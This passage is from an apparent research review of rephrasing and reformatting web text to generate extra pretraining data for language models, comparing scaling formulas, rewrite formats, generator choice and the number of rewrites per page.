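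The effect of model size is less clear. REWIRE's gain grew from 1.0 point at 1 billion parameters to 2.5 at 7 billion, and in the Portuguese study only the larger model benefited consistently. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and fitted the formula

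loss = E + A / N^α + B / (D + ηD′)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of original tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The value of η, between 0 and 1, is what each extra token is worth compared with a token of new text. It falls as D′ grows, so the extra text can only ever be worth a limited amount. As a multiple of the original text, this limit is

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

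The fitted exponents ρ and σ are −0.42 and −0.41 for repetition and −1.52 and −1.30 for paraphrasing, so paraphrasing loses value much faster as models and datasets grow. With 20 tokens of original text per parameter, the formula gives a 50-million-parameter model a limit of about 11 times the original text for repetition and 18 times for paraphrasing. For a 600-million-parameter model, the limits are about 4 times and 0.7 times. Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrasing will be ineffective from 7 billion parameters, although they tested no models near that size.

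They measured loss on ordinary web text, and their paraphrases were questions, tables and maths problems. Training on such text could easily make a model better at answering test questions without making it better at predicting web pages. Scarcity also matters, because the formula favours paraphrasing more when text is scarce, and the larger model in the Portuguese study had fewer than two tokens of original Portuguese per parameter.

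### Separating wording from the other changes

A rewritten web page is usually cleaner than the original, and it may also be laid out as questions and answers or contain facts that the generator added. Any of these differences could raise a test score without making the model less dependent on particular phrases.

The format has a large effect. Niklaus and colleagues used good web pages for half of the training text and rewrites of such pages for the other half, with the following scores.

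| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| More good web pages | 11.82 |
| Wikipedia-style rewording | 13.14 |
| Questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues found that plain rewording scored 1.3 points higher than the original pages, well above the variation they measured between runs. Rewording looks useless in their comparison because they set these scores against 13.77, the score for a different and better web collection. Question formats gained about twice as much as plain rewording, though some of the extra gain may come from training text that resembles the tests. With a stronger generator, they found that the table format, which adds a question about each table, improved one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

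Yu and Xiong (2026) separated rephrasing from reformatting more directly in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Rephrasing kept the document's structure, while reformatting turned the document into questions, comparisons or worked reasoning. Yu and Xiong trained the generators that rewrote the documents to stay faithful to the source, and they trained models with 400 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens of web text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

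| Training text | Nine tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Originals repeated | 46.8 | 35.2 |
| Originals and rephrased text | 48.1 | 38.3 |
| Originals and reformatted text | 48.6 | 35.2 |
| Originals and both | 50.3 | 38.7 |
| New web text | 51.2 | 43.0 |

Rephrasing accounted for nearly all the improvement on HellaSwag, while reformatting alone produced none. Reformatting helped more with questions about knowledge and common sense. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that auxiliary views taught facts better than paraphrases did. But Yu and Xiong's rephrasing also removed stray web-page fragments, so its benefit may come from cleaner text as well as new wording. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise compares Wikipedia-style rewording to an aggressive form of filtering.

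The generator's own knowledge seems to matter in some cases. Two-fifths of WRAP's gain on the eight general tests came from one of them, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator corrected such misconceptions as it reworded the pages. *RePro* (2025) suggests that much of the benefit of question-and-answer text written by a 30-billion-parameter model may have a similar cause.

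Other results make this an unlikely explanation for most of the gains. When Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models write the maths problems, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76), though the larger one surely contained more knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that better generators did not reliably write better training text. When Yu and Xiong stopped rewarding their generators for faithfulness, the average fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. Extra content from a small generator may be wrong. Before training, Yu and Xiong's generator gave an incorrect or unsupported answer in 57% of its reformatted texts.

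To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment has to change only the number of rewrites and keep the style and generator the same. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using a 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens of web text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Loss on ordinary web pages fell steadily as the number of rewrites grew, from 3.55 with none to 3.41 with 32, where it levelled off. The researchers estimate that a model trained without rewrites would need 1.48 times as much web text to reach the same loss.

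This is the strongest evidence here that variety itself helps. The test pages were not in the style of the rewrites, so the model could not gain just by matching their format. The researchers had also already tuned the comparison model to limit overfitting. The 32 rewrites may still have passed on more of the generator's knowledge than one did. Placing all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64 without any new wording, so the arrangement of the text also matters.

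Some of the benefit of variety may be unrelated to meaning. In the experiment on Korean web pages, replacing random tokens lowered the loss after 32 passes from 7.61 to 6.87, but lowered the best loss only from 4.89 to 4.83. Such noise mainly delays memorisation, much as larger batches did for Lee and colleagues. It works less well than rewriting. A model that Maini and colleagues trained on text altered by synonym substitution or random deletion predicted new text significantly worse than a model trained on originals and rewrites.

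### New wordings and new frequent phrases

Rewriting gives each document more wordings, but it can make the wording of the whole collection more uniform. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of adjacent words in samples of equal length. Raw web text had the most, followed by REWIRE's rewrites, and Wikipedia-style rewording and question-and-answer text had fewer still. Training on the rewrites alone gave worse average scores than training on the best raw text, and training on a mix of the two gave the best scores.

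A generator's stock phrases can therefore become frequent phrases in the new training data. Given the maths prompt, a Qwen3 model began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the heading "Problem:". SmolLM2, a generator of the same size, produced 1,897 different openings. Training on SmolLM2's texts led to an average score of 16.6 over four formats, compared with 14.5 for Qwen3's. SmolLM2's texts did better even though only 68% of a sample of its maths texts had complete solutions, while all of Qwen3's did. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text.

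A uniform layout could become a shortcut, just as headings such as "Context:" led Tülu 3 to give one-word answers. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this, and scores might even rise, because a model trained on thousands of question-and-answer pages does better on tests that look like them. None of these studies measured the paraphrase cost of the finished models. SimpleQA comes closest, since its questions are worded differently from encyclopaedia articles, but each question has only one wording. Rewording those questions for the two versions of K2 trained on rewrites would directly test whether ten wordings of a text make a model less dependent on phrasing than one wording repeated ten times.
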